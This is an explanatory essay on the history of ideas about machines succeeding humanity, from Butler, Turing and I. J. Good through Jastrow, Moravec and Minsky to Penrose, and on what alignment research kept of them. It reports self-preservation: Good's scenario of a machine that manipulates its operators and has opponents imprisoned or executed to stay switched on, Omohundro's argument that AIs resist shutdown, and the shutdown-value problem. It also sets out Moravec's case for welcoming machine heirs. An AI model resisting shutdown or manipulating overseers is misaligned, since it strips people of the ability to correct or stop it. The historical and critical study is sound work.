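# Machine successors to humanity: the ideas of the 1970s to 1990s and what AI safety kept of them

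## What people meant by a machine successor, and what was in print by 1975

A machine successor is an artificial intelligence, or a population of them, that replaces humanity as the leading intelligence on Earth. The idea appeared in a newspaper letter in 1863, Alan Turing raised it on British radio in 1951, and by 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed how it might happen quickly. From the mid-1970s to the late 1990s, a small number of scientists, novelists and online groups argued over whether it would happen and whether anyone should mind. Only some of their ideas passed into present-day AI safety research.

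People who discuss machine successors often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that machines will surpass people at intellectual work. The second is that machines will replace people, which may mean that humans lose the leading position but survive, or that they die out. The third is that all this would be good, or that it would be bad. Each claim can hold without the others. Chess programs have been stronger than any human champion for many years, and people still play chess against each other and pay to watch. A machine can also take over work that it does worse than a person, if it is cheaper. And even a well-supported forecast of replacement does not settle whether to welcome it. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected replacement and was content with it.

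### Butler and Turing

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, was living in New Zealand when he sent *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) to a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, as a letter signed Cellarius. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, with usefulness to man taking the place of natural selection. He asked what sort of creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it themselves.

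Butler's machines surpass and rule humans but leave them alive and comfortable. According to the letter, man becomes to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and is probably better off than in his wild state. The machines depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them, at least until they develop reproductive organs of their own. After several paragraphs of this, Butler called for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if this was already impossible, then the servitude had begun. The tone is mock-solemn (a footnote identifies a rudimentary organ on the underside of a tobacco pipe), and the letter shouldn't be read as a forecast. But Butler did separate the claim that machines would surpass and rule humans from the questions of whether humans would survive and whether the result would be good, and he gave two opposite answers to the last.

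Turing, the British mathematician who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, spoke on BBC radio twice in 1951. His talk on 15 May was part of a series by five computing pioneers on the Third Programme, a highbrow service. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, estimates that a broadcast there drew around 90,000 listeners. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, had told listeners that a computer follows its instructions blindly and without thinking. Turing told them that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. He also said that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought the species would still feel humbled.

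Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His brief reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He cited Butler for the outcome but did not say plainly what he thought of it.

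### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In December 1958 he lectured at an IBM laboratory in New York State, mostly on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The computer programs he could cite played checkers and chess and proved theorems in logic and geometry. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the published lecture. Late in it, Good introduced a new idea, that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" will clearly occur at that point, and that all problems of science and technology will be handed over to the machines. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

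The full argument followed six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proceeds like this:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design.
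4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth needs a further premise, that each improvement makes the next one about as easy to find. Good gave no argument for this premise. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 50 per cent, the next by 25 and the next by 12.5, with the gain halving each time. The machine keeps improving for ever but never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level. If every redesign instead raises its ability by 50 per cent, the machine passes fifty times its starting level by the tenth. Whether an explosion occurs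 depends on which of these patterns machine design resembles, and nobody had any data on that in 1965.

Good answered two other objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone able to build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment until nobody would recognise it.

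Butler's reassurance also fails here, because it held only as long as machines needed humans in order to reproduce, and a machine that designs its own successors needs them less. Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist J. M. Keynes's estimated value to the world, but noted that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. Yet his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. The condition in the fifth step is also odd, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, so they must already be able to trust it.

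Good changed his predicted dates several times, and Muehlhauser (2016) collected them in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. In 1959 Good thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a hundred years, and guessed that, if so, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978. He reasoned that the hard part was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby, and from a baby to a baby Newton, was mainly a matter of expense. In the 1965 paper he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before 2000. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

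That last date comes from Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), which called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Two passages, which Luke Muehlhauser reprinted in an earlier timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), matter for what came later.

Good reported that some people thought it enough to be ready to cut the machine's power. In the scenario he imagined, the machine recommends who should operate it, picking older men who will not worry about losing their jobs, and advises paying them well. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Until near the end, the machine uses no force, only advice that people in authority find sensible. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's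 "motivation", as they do with politicians. He did not explain in that passage why a machine would want to stay switched on, though the scenario needs such a reason.

In the other passage, Good supposed that machines had taken over and humans had died out. The machines' society might still be complex and interesting, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to take an interest, and all of it would be pointless, "a zombie world". Good assigned this world a utility of zero, which made it preferable to the many human societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, since he considered their utility negative. He compared the zombie world only with wretched societies, not with a human future that goes well. His objection also depends entirely on the machines lacking consciousness, so it doesn't apply to successors who could feel and enjoy things.

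### The machines of the mid-1970s

No laboratory had anything like this. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI whom Muehlhauser quotes, judged that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s were of no use outside carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. Shakey, Stanford's celebrated mobile robot, could barely get along a straight corridor. In 1966 an official American committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text, and the government cancelled its translation projects. Funding for neural networks, the design Good had expected to succeed, nearly vanished after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits. In 1973 the Lighthill report led the British government to stop supporting AI research in all but two universities. The boom that some historians see after 1975 was in expert systems, programs that give advice within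 one narrow speciality. Even so, many computer scientists took the prospect of machines with human ability seriously. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected such machines within 20 years, a further 32 per cent expected them within 50, and 42 per cent thought they would take longer. Later claims were bold in how soon they expected these machines and in what they predicted would happen afterwards.

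### Where the argument took place, and who took part

Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and much of this did appear first in fiction. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines built to serve, obey and protect people end up running every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a military computer takes over the planet. From the 1970s the argument also appeared in popular magazines and trade books, then on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups older than the web, and on electronic mailing lists.

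The evidence from these places is uneven. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and his denial is easy to believe because the reporter also misspelt Shakey and called Turing "Ronald". The mailing list of the extropians, a Californian movement for overcoming human limits by technology, began in 1991, but *AI Risk & Opportunity* records an agreement among subscribers to keep the early discussions private.

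The main people, by the date of the work or the founding for which they matter here, are:

- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Computer Power and Human Reason*.
- 1981: Robert Jastrow, astronomer and popular science writer, *The Enchanted Loom*.
- 1988: Hans Moravec, roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, *Mind Children*.
- 1988: Max More, philosopher, co-founder of the magazine *Extropy*.
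- 1993: Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist, whose essay on the "Singularity" places a limit on forecasting at the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, philosopher at Oxford, *Superintelligence*.

### What the alignment field works on

Yudkowsky and Bostrom connect the older debate with the research field now called alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This definition does not address whether machines ought to succeed us, so a system that faithfully served somebody who wanted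 humanity replaced would count as aligned.

Much AI safety work concerns the gap between an instruction and what the person giving it meant. Bostrom's stock example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Telling it to stop at a million does not obviously help, because it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, and so it turns the Earth into equipment for recounting them. Developers train present-day systems on data instead of writing out their goals, so researchers also have to find out what a system has learned to pursue.

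Another part of the field studies Good's off switch. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained why a machine would resist being shut down, which Good's scenario had not done. A system with almost any goal can pursue it better by continuing to exist, so it can resist shutdown without fearing death. Burden and colleagues describe an attempt by Nate Soares and others to solve this problem by attaching a value to shutdown. They found that the system resists shutdown if the value is too low and has a motive to make its overseers press the button if the value is too high. If the designers set the value so that the system is indifferent between shutting down and continuing, it has reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

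## Jastrow and Moravec: machines as humanity's heirs

Good could not say whether an ultraintelligent machine would be a benefit or a disaster, but Robert Jastrow and Hans Moravec expected a benefit. Jastrow was an astronomer who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. In the mid-1970s, Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford, trying to get a vehicle with a television camera to steer itself around obstacles. Both thought machines would overtake people as the leading intelligence, but they described the machines as humanity's offspring and so did not treat the prospect as a defeat.

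### Jastrow's silicon species

In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a 1978 essay for *Time*, Jastrow predicted that in about 15 years people would see the computer as "an emergent form of life". He anticipated the objection that computers lack the drives of living things, and replied that programmers can put in whatever drives are useful, as evolution did with our ancestors. Arthur Samuel had set two IBM computers to learn checkers by playing each other, and they learned slowly until he made them look further ahead whenever they were losing. After that they learned fast, and one beat a champion who had not lost to a human in eight years.

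Jastrow also compared the growth of computers with that of the brain. Computer power had risen tenfold every eight years since 1946, while the human brain had not grown in 100,000 years, and a skull of fixed size limits how much wiring it can hold. He expected silicon to begin matching the brain in the 1990s, after which people and machines would work together for a while. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College and a pioneer of computing, thought this partnership would be permanent. People would supply electricity and spare parts, and computers would look after society in return. Jastrow disagreed, writing on the second page of the *Time* essay that the partnership "will not last very long" because human evolution was "a nearly finished chapter". He thought a new species would arise out of man, as man had arisen out of *Homo erectus*, and that it was "more likely to be made of silicon".

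He expected this to take about a million years. He based that figure on the pace of past evolution, which is odd because his whole reason for favoring silicon was that computers improve faster than that. At the growth rate he quoted, computers become ten billion times more powerful in 80 years. Perhaps he meant that the partnership would be short by geological standards, but the essay doesn't make this clear.

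Jastrow was franker about the ending in an interview with *Penthouse* the same year, parts of which appear in Afflictor's *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging Form Of Life*. He said the silicon beings would have no human emotions, but they might enjoy something like music or art, and curiosity might drive them. People might continue to serve them in a symbiosis. When the interviewer asked whether the computers would eventually triumph, Jastrow said yes, in the way that mammals triumphed over the dinosaurs. He meant this as reassurance that there would be no war, although mammals became dominant only after the dinosaurs had died out.

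Jastrow's *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) is gentler. Most of it is a history of the brain, in which evolution builds new parts on top of old ones. The cerebral cortex grew over the centres of instinct we inherited from reptiles and early mammals, and those centres still work underneath it. Jastrow expected the next step to follow the same pattern, with "a still newer and greater brain" joining the cortex and working with it. On this account, the successor would include our brains, much as our brains include those older centres. He ended by suggesting that a person might transfer his mind to a machine and live on there.

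Reviewers liked Jastrow's storytelling more than his science. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1981) wished for "more facts and less fancy". The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, writing in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, thought the short final part on computers was provocative and "conceivably correct in outline", but he couldn't accept the rest. Jastrow had presented the history of life as a steady climb towards intelligence and concluded that the climb would continue past us. Gould replied that computers do not breed, so even a real trend in biology would not show where industry goes next. He also saw no such trend in the history of life, in which human beings are one twig on a bush with millions of branches. Most multicellular creatures are insects, which do very well without getting any cleverer, and for five-sixths of its history life consisted of microbes that hardly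 changed.

Gould's objection removes Jastrow's reason for expecting a successor, but it doesn't show that there won't be one. It also removes the only support for the million-year figure. The remaining question is how far machines fall short of a brain and how fast they are catching up. Moravec had been working on that since the early 1970s.

### How much computing a brain does

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (revised in 1978), started from the complaint that his programs needed several minutes to process each camera picture, so comparing two versions of a program took hours. Most artificial intelligence researchers thought that their computers were adequate and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled his adviser John McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought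 that it needed much faster machines. He compared his colleagues to people designing perfect aeroplanes before anyone had a decent engine, and wrote that with enough power anything will fly.

He estimated the shortfall from human vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so one can treat each view that the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points.
2. A thin layer of neurons applies one simple operation, such as finding edges, to a whole picture. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, so it applies about a thousand operations to each picture.
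3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second. Human vision therefore performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a million-point image.
4. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to perform one such operation, even with a program that somebody had carefully tuned by hand.
5. So the computer was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

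Moravec then divided the figure by ten, because a general-purpose computer can skip the parts of a picture that do not matter. That left 160,000, which he rounded down to 100,000.

Moravec's second estimate covers the whole brain and uses a measure from information theory. If a device can move from its present state to any of *N* equally likely next states, the move carries log₂ *N* bits, and dividing by the time it takes gives the device's power in bits per second. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to switch a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10 computer could execute any of 2²⁷ combinations of instruction, register and memory location each microsecond, which gives 27 million bits per second. He lowered this to about 8.5 million because different sequences of instructions often end in the same result. He called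 the ratio of brain to computer "about a million", although it is about 1.5 million with the higher PDP-10 figure and nearly 5 million with the lower one.

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, argued that the two results support each other. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so a gap of 100,000 for vision implies a gap of a million for the whole brain. The agreement is looser than it looks, because without the cut for skipped operations the vision estimate would imply a gap of 16 million. The second method also has a deeper problem. It measures how unpredictably a device can change, so a box of switches flipping at random would score as highly as the same box solving equations. Moravec partly recognized this, noting that a computer's power would come out astronomical if one counted all the ways its atoms could be rearranged.

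The estimate from vision is the better of the two because it compares a brain and a computer on the same task. Its weakness is the assumption that the cortex does as much computation for its size as the retina, which nobody had measured. Moravec continued to base his estimates on the retina for the rest of his career.

Moravec used the falling price of computing to estimate when machines would match the brain. The price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and another tenfold in the five years after that. A thousand dollars already bought a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10, so a million such machines, costing a billion dollars, would match a brain. In ten years, the same computing power would cost a million dollars. If the software kept pace, he expected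 machines that think as well as people to appear in the second half of the 1980s, and to cost about as much as a pocket calculator 15 years later.

### The date that moved, then stopped

Moravec returned to the forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988), in *The Universal Robot* (1991), and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He reviewed his own record in 2004.

| Text | Power needed to match a brain (operations per second) | When |
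|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay, revised 1978 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, for a million dollars |
| *The Endless Frontier*, 1978 | 1 trillion | At great cost in a decade, cheaply by 2000; "truly smart machines" by 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| *The Universal Robot*, 1991 | 10 trillion | Hardware in less than 50 years; robots that reason like people, 2030–2040 |
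| *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998 | 100 trillion | Cheap machines in the 2020s |
| *Robot Predictions Evolution*, 2004 | 100 trillion | About 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

The date of 2010 came from an analogy with evolution, which had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long to reach simple vertebrates, and about as long again to reach humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and half-intelligent programs by 1980, so the next step, the equivalent of humans, was due in 2010. Gould's complaint about Jastrow applies fully to this analogy.

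The other changes are better justified. For *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from what the retina was known to do by the number of neurons, which raised the requirement tenfold. For its successor, *Robot* (1999), he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, raising it another tenfold. In the 1998 version, a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, the retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, and the brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying these gives 100 trillion instructions per second.

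The other problem was the supply of computing power. Moravec found that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper, but laboratories used the savings to buy more of them. He also remembered his first forecast as less optimistic than it was. In 2004 he described it as depending on an effort the size of the Apollo programme and a few billion dollars, but in the 1978 revision of the essay he had expected ordinary price falls to deliver the machine for a million dollars.

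So the predicted date did recede, from the late 1980s to about 2030, but it hasn't moved since *Mind Children*, and in 2026 it looks like a good forecast of hardware. The fastest consumer graphics card of 2025 had a list price of about $2,000, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, and performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. These are streams of identical operations, less flexible than the instructions Moravec was counting, though neural networks need little else. Whether a brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion operations a second is as uncertain as ever. The progress in software is harder to dismiss, because AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

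In 1998 Moravec thought that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial human while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI companies have since spent vastly more than that on training single models, because the owner of a trained model can copy it a million times. Moravec described such copying in the same paper, where he wrote that big computers at the factory would work through large sets of training data and copy the results into any number of robots.

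Household robots are arriving later than predicted. *The Universal Robot* predicted that they would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, and a note that accompanied *Hans Moravec's Speech* (1992) on Usenet expressed hope for machines that could at least clean by the end of the decade. In 2010 the household robot that most people could buy was a small vacuum cleaner. Moravec himself had given a good explanation of why this might happen. He argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning over perhaps 100,000, so reasoning is easier to copy, however hard it feels. He pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and walking, hand–eye coordination and social life on the peaks. As of 2026, machines are good at chess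 and theorem-proving. They also learned to hold conversations, which belong on one of his peaks, long before they could do housework.

### Why the heirs should be welcome

Moravec believed that competition would displace people whether or not they wanted it. He also made the fullest case of the period for welcoming machine heirs.

The case starts from a claim about inheritance, which Moravec put most clearly in 1991. Human beings pass on some information through their genes and the rest from mind to mind, through example, language, books and, lately, machines. The cultural part already contains far more information than the genetic part and changes far faster. On this view, once robots are fully intelligent, our culture can survive without our biology. Such a robot has learned its skills from people, and people have shaped its values. That makes it a child of the mind, much as a son or daughter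 is a child of the body, and parents do not normally regard a child who surpasses them as a calamity.

If one grants that, Moravec's further consolations have some force. According to the 1976 essay, the machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should" preserve everything that people think important, including the information in their minds and genes. It could also bring back living humans, even a whole community of them, if the occasion arose. *The Endless Frontier* changes "probably should" to "will certainly" without offering a new argument. Even if the machines kept this promise, they would decide whether the preserved humans ever lived again.

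He also pointed out that our biology means each of us will die anyway. We can hope for immortality only through our children and our culture, he argued, so we should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible. This is a fair reply to someone who objects only on their own behalf, but a much weaker one to people who can face their own deaths because they expect other human beings to carry on.

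The argument from safety is the strongest of the three. Given enough time, something will appear that can destroy a civilisation, such as a lethal virus, an asteroid, or invaders from a culture that never slowed its own progress. A large and varied civilisation is more likely to see the danger coming and to survive it. Moravec therefore called any attempt to hold back growth "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". This is hard to dispute over millions of years, but it has little weight over decades. Large asteroids strike many millions of years apart, so waiting a century to get the machines right would add almost nothing to the risk from them. The argument also supports growth in general, and supports replacing people only if the replacements count as us, since otherwise the replacement would itself end the human race.

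So the whole case depends on comparing robots with children. Near the start of *The Universal Robot*, Moravec says that robots will make more and more of their own decisions and will "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own", but near the end he describes them as "sharing our goals". Real children develop their own purposes and also share our goals, but they start with a human nature that no robot has. Moravec did describe a safeguard, which is a kind of conditioning. In a passage of *Mind Children* that Leithauser (1989) quoted in *No Loyalty to DNA*, in *The New Yorker*, a large and dangerous robot carries a detector that sends it a "pain" signal when people are near, so that it becomes shy and hurts fewer of them. That might prevent accidents, but it would not give a robot any interest in keeping our culture going.

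### Moving a mind out of its brain

Moravec accepted that some readers would want more than heirs. In the 1976 essay, he suggested that "the egomaniacs among us" could join the machines. He first considered genetic engineering but dismissed it as building robots out of protein, a poor material that tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Instead, he proposed what people now call uploading.

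The patient lies awake under a local anaesthetic with the skull open. A computer powerful enough to match a brain stands on the next table, with no program to run. The surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface and writes a program that behaves as the clump does. Fine wires give the program the same signals as the clump, and the patient and the surgeon compare the results. The surgeon then fits tiny relays around the clump and gives the patient a button that cuts it out of the circuit and connects the program in its place. The patient should notice nothing when pressing it. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the dead clump and starts on its neighbour. By the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer. The patient has stayed conscious throughout, without losing a train of thought.

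The procedure also works as an argument, because it divides a change that most people would refuse into hundreds of millions of steps too small to object to. The patient can test and reverse each step before agreeing to it.

Moravec described several advantages of living as a program. A control marked "speed" lets the person think a thousand times faster. The person can also be copied onto magnetic tape as a backup in case of accidents, or travel to the Moon by radio. If the original stays awake during the trip, there will be two people with different memories. He thought that anyone who understood the programs well enough could merge the two again.

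Moravec thought merging would also work between strangers. Since no one could carry all the world's knowledge, somebody else would nearly always have better skills and memories than one's own, and the temptation to swap would be overwhelming. He expected a "gradual erosion of individuality" and the growth of a powerful community mind. In *The Endless Frontier* he told readers more bluntly that in the long run they would remember mostly other people's experiences, and that "the very concept of you will become fuzzy". He also wanted to include dolphins, elephants and giant squid, if anyone could work out the translation.

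The operation, then, only delays the loss of the person the egomaniac wants to preserve. Moravec never promised that the person would last. He introduced the operation as a way to keep our humanness "at least temporarily until we think of something better". Unlike the archive, the operation allows for consent. Someone who agrees to every step may end up unrecognisable without having been wronged, as happens over an ordinary lifetime, though consent means less if those who refuse cannot keep up. The extropians later began to plan for uploading.

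### From the essays to the books

Moravec said he wrote *Mind Children* to present his ideas "more rigorously and more dispassionately". Harvard University Press asked McCarthy for his opinion of the manuscript. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), McCarthy recommended publication because he thought the book would stretch many people's imaginations. He also asked Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking, especially about molecule-sized computers.

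Moravec is more careful about computing power in the book than in the essays, and bolder about nearly everything else. He adds gentler ways for a mind to leave the brain. In one, a device in the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain monitors the signals between them, later begins to add messages of its own, and takes over as the brain fades with age. He also proposes raising the dead with an immense simulator, made perhaps from the matter of a neutron star. It would run the history of the Earth atom by atom, and people could go in and bring its inhabitants out. Moravec bases this on what he calls the "pattern-identity position", that a person is a pattern and that any faithful copy of the pattern is that person.

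Leithauser, a novelist and poet, found the book thought-provoking on every page but too cheerful. The prologue describes people as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", and Leithauser doubted that anyone could separate the two and still have a human being. He thought mortality shapes the way we live so thoroughly that humanity might make itself extinct by becoming immortal. He also noticed a small sleight of hand, in which Moravec introduces a robot's success and danger signals as "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks and then drops the quotation marks.

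Other readers, including Joseph Weizenbaum, were angrier. *Moravec's Mind Age* (Easton, 1997) reviewed the manuscript of a sequel to *Mind Children* that Bantam had cancelled and another publisher was about to release. In the manuscript, Moravec reported that a few critics had used words like "horrific", "nightmare" and "immoral". Its last chapter, modelled on Turing's 1950 paper, addresses the objections to machine thought one at a time, which *Mind Children* did not do. Oxford University Press published the sequel as *Robot*.

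The predicted fate of ordinary people became kinder over time. In the 1976 essay, humans are a "parasitic drag" on the first societies in space, and the ratio of people to machines falls towards zero. In the 1991 version, the machines have moved their industry off the planet and subsidise a nature preserve there, so that "meek humans would inherit the earth". According to Easton, the sequel considers at length what an economy run by autonomous machines would mean for people, and concludes that most of them will be content to live in idle bliss while a few adventurous ones take robot bodies and leave. This later picture is close to Butler's idea of man as the machines' well-kept horse or dog, and the preserve lasts only as long as the machines keep subsidising it.

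### Minsky: "they will be our children"

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and much more established than Moravec, took up the phrase "mind-children" in his *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). His argument started from medicine. Better health care has raised the average human lifespan but not the maximum, which he put at about 115 years. He argued that replacing organs would help, but a transplanted brain would be somebody else's, so we would have to repair and extend our own brains piece by piece until we had replaced every part.

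Minsky argued that the quantities involved in copying a brain are manageable. Experiments by Thomas Landauer at Bell Communications Research suggested that people retain no more than about two bits of information a second. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day would retain about three billion bits in a hundred years, less than a compact disc holds. A copy of the brain would need trillions of parts, but it need not reproduce every detail, because each system in a living body has evolved to be unaffected by most of what happens inside the smaller systems within it. If a million tiny construction machines each placed a thousand parts a second, they would assemble a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. Nobody had such machines, and Minsky relied on nanotechnology, the building of devices atom by atom, to supply them.

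Minsky believed that by the end of this process we would have turned ourselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He wrote that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". In his view, we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and our job is to see that their work does not end in "meaningless waste".

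Minsky used "us" for two kinds of successor that Moravec had kept apart. A woman who replaces her brain over many years has a claim to be the same person, or at least that person's continuation, but a mind that engineers design from nothing to think a million times faster than we do has no such history to support that claim. Minsky did ask what such minds should know, how many of them we should make and who should decide what they are like, but he left these questions unanswered. When he tried the article out on several audiences, he was amazed that at least three-quarters of the people seemed to think life was already too long, while his scientist friends wanted centuries more. He concluded that people so resigned to death might be dangerous, but he could instead have questioned whether he and his friends were the right people to speak for the species.

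### Penrose's objection, and what Moravec could say to it

*Mind Children* takes for granted that a suitable program would have a mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose challenged this assumption in *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his review for The New York Review of Books. He didn't think Moravec's forecast was absurd if one accepted that thinking is computation, though he thought forty years might be too short. He complained that Moravec never told readers that the assumption was disputed, and laid out what would follow from each of three views.

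- If the brain is in effect a computer, and the right computation is conscious whatever runs it, then something like Moravec's future is coming and people will have to face it.
- If a computer could imitate everything that a brain does without being aware of anything, as the philosopher John Searle held, then machines could still overtake us and take charge. Consciousness on Earth would have surrendered to "insentient robots".
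- If consciousness depends on physical processes that no computation can imitate, which was Penrose's own view, then computers will never truly understand anything, and people will go on giving the directions.

Searle's view does the most damage to the case for machines as heirs, because all of Moravec's consolations assume that the machines have minds. If Searle is right, machine succession would lead to Good's zombie world, where the records are in order but nobody conscious is left to read them.

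Penrose also attacked the operation, which he found horrific. The surgery might destroy a little awareness with each piece of brain. A patient might not notice the first small loss, and there would be less of the patient left to notice each later one. Pressing the button could not rule this out, because if the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the neurons sent, the patient will report that nothing has changed even if awareness has been lost.

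Moravec could answer that this proves too much. A patient who was gradually losing awareness would still describe sunsets, complain of headaches and sincerely deny that anything was wrong. If such reports count for nothing, nobody has grounds to believe that anyone else is conscious. This is a good reply, but it shifts the burden of proof without showing that the patient would remain conscious.

Penrose's own view is easier to test. He wrote that computers would never achieve genuine understanding, insight or intelligence, however fast they became. In January 1990 the moderator of the Usenet group sci.nanotech, who signed himself JoSH, remarked that if people could build smart machines, then Penrose was wrong. Machines that find original proofs of famous open problems are very strong evidence against Penrose's claim as a forecast of what computers can do. His defenders can still argue that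 such machines lack "genuine" understanding, but no performance could ever count against that argument.

That test doesn't bear on Searle's view, because his view allows machines to be as clever as one likes. Minsky thought that all such arguments assume what they set out to prove, "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". In his best-known argument, Searle imagines a man who follows written rules to conduct a conversation in Chinese without understanding a word of it. Moravec (1999), in a letter about the *New York Times* review "Hello, HAL", objected that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of genuinely intelligent talk. This is a useful correction for anyone who pictures a clerk with a phrasebook, but the slowness of the process doesn't show that it involves any understanding.

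Lovejoy (1990) gave a more promising reply in the same Usenet discussion. *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec* grants that identical behaviour does not prove identical experience, but argues that we believe other people are conscious partly because they are built as we are. Lovejoy held that an artificial brain that worked on the same principles, with the same structures and processes, would almost certainly be conscious too. This argument applies better to Moravec's surgical patient, whose program copies a particular brain clump by clump, than to Moravec's mind children, which engineers would design in whatever way worked best.

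## Weizenbaum: machines should not take the place of people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was among the angriest readers of *Mind Children*. He cared little whether Moravec's predicted dates were right. Since the early 1970s he had held that people should keep some kinds of work for themselves even if machines could do it well. He came to this view through a program he had written.

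### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

Weizenbaum grew up in a Jewish family in Berlin and was 13 when they fled to the United States. He studied mathematics, helped to automate the Bank of America's cheque processing, and joined MIT in 1963. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces his conversation program, ELIZA, to a program Weizenbaum had described in 1962, which played five-in-a-row and looked cleverer than it was. Weizenbaum wrote that whoever writes such a program sets out to fool people. He proposed measuring success as the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on, and then explained the trick so that anyone could repeat it.

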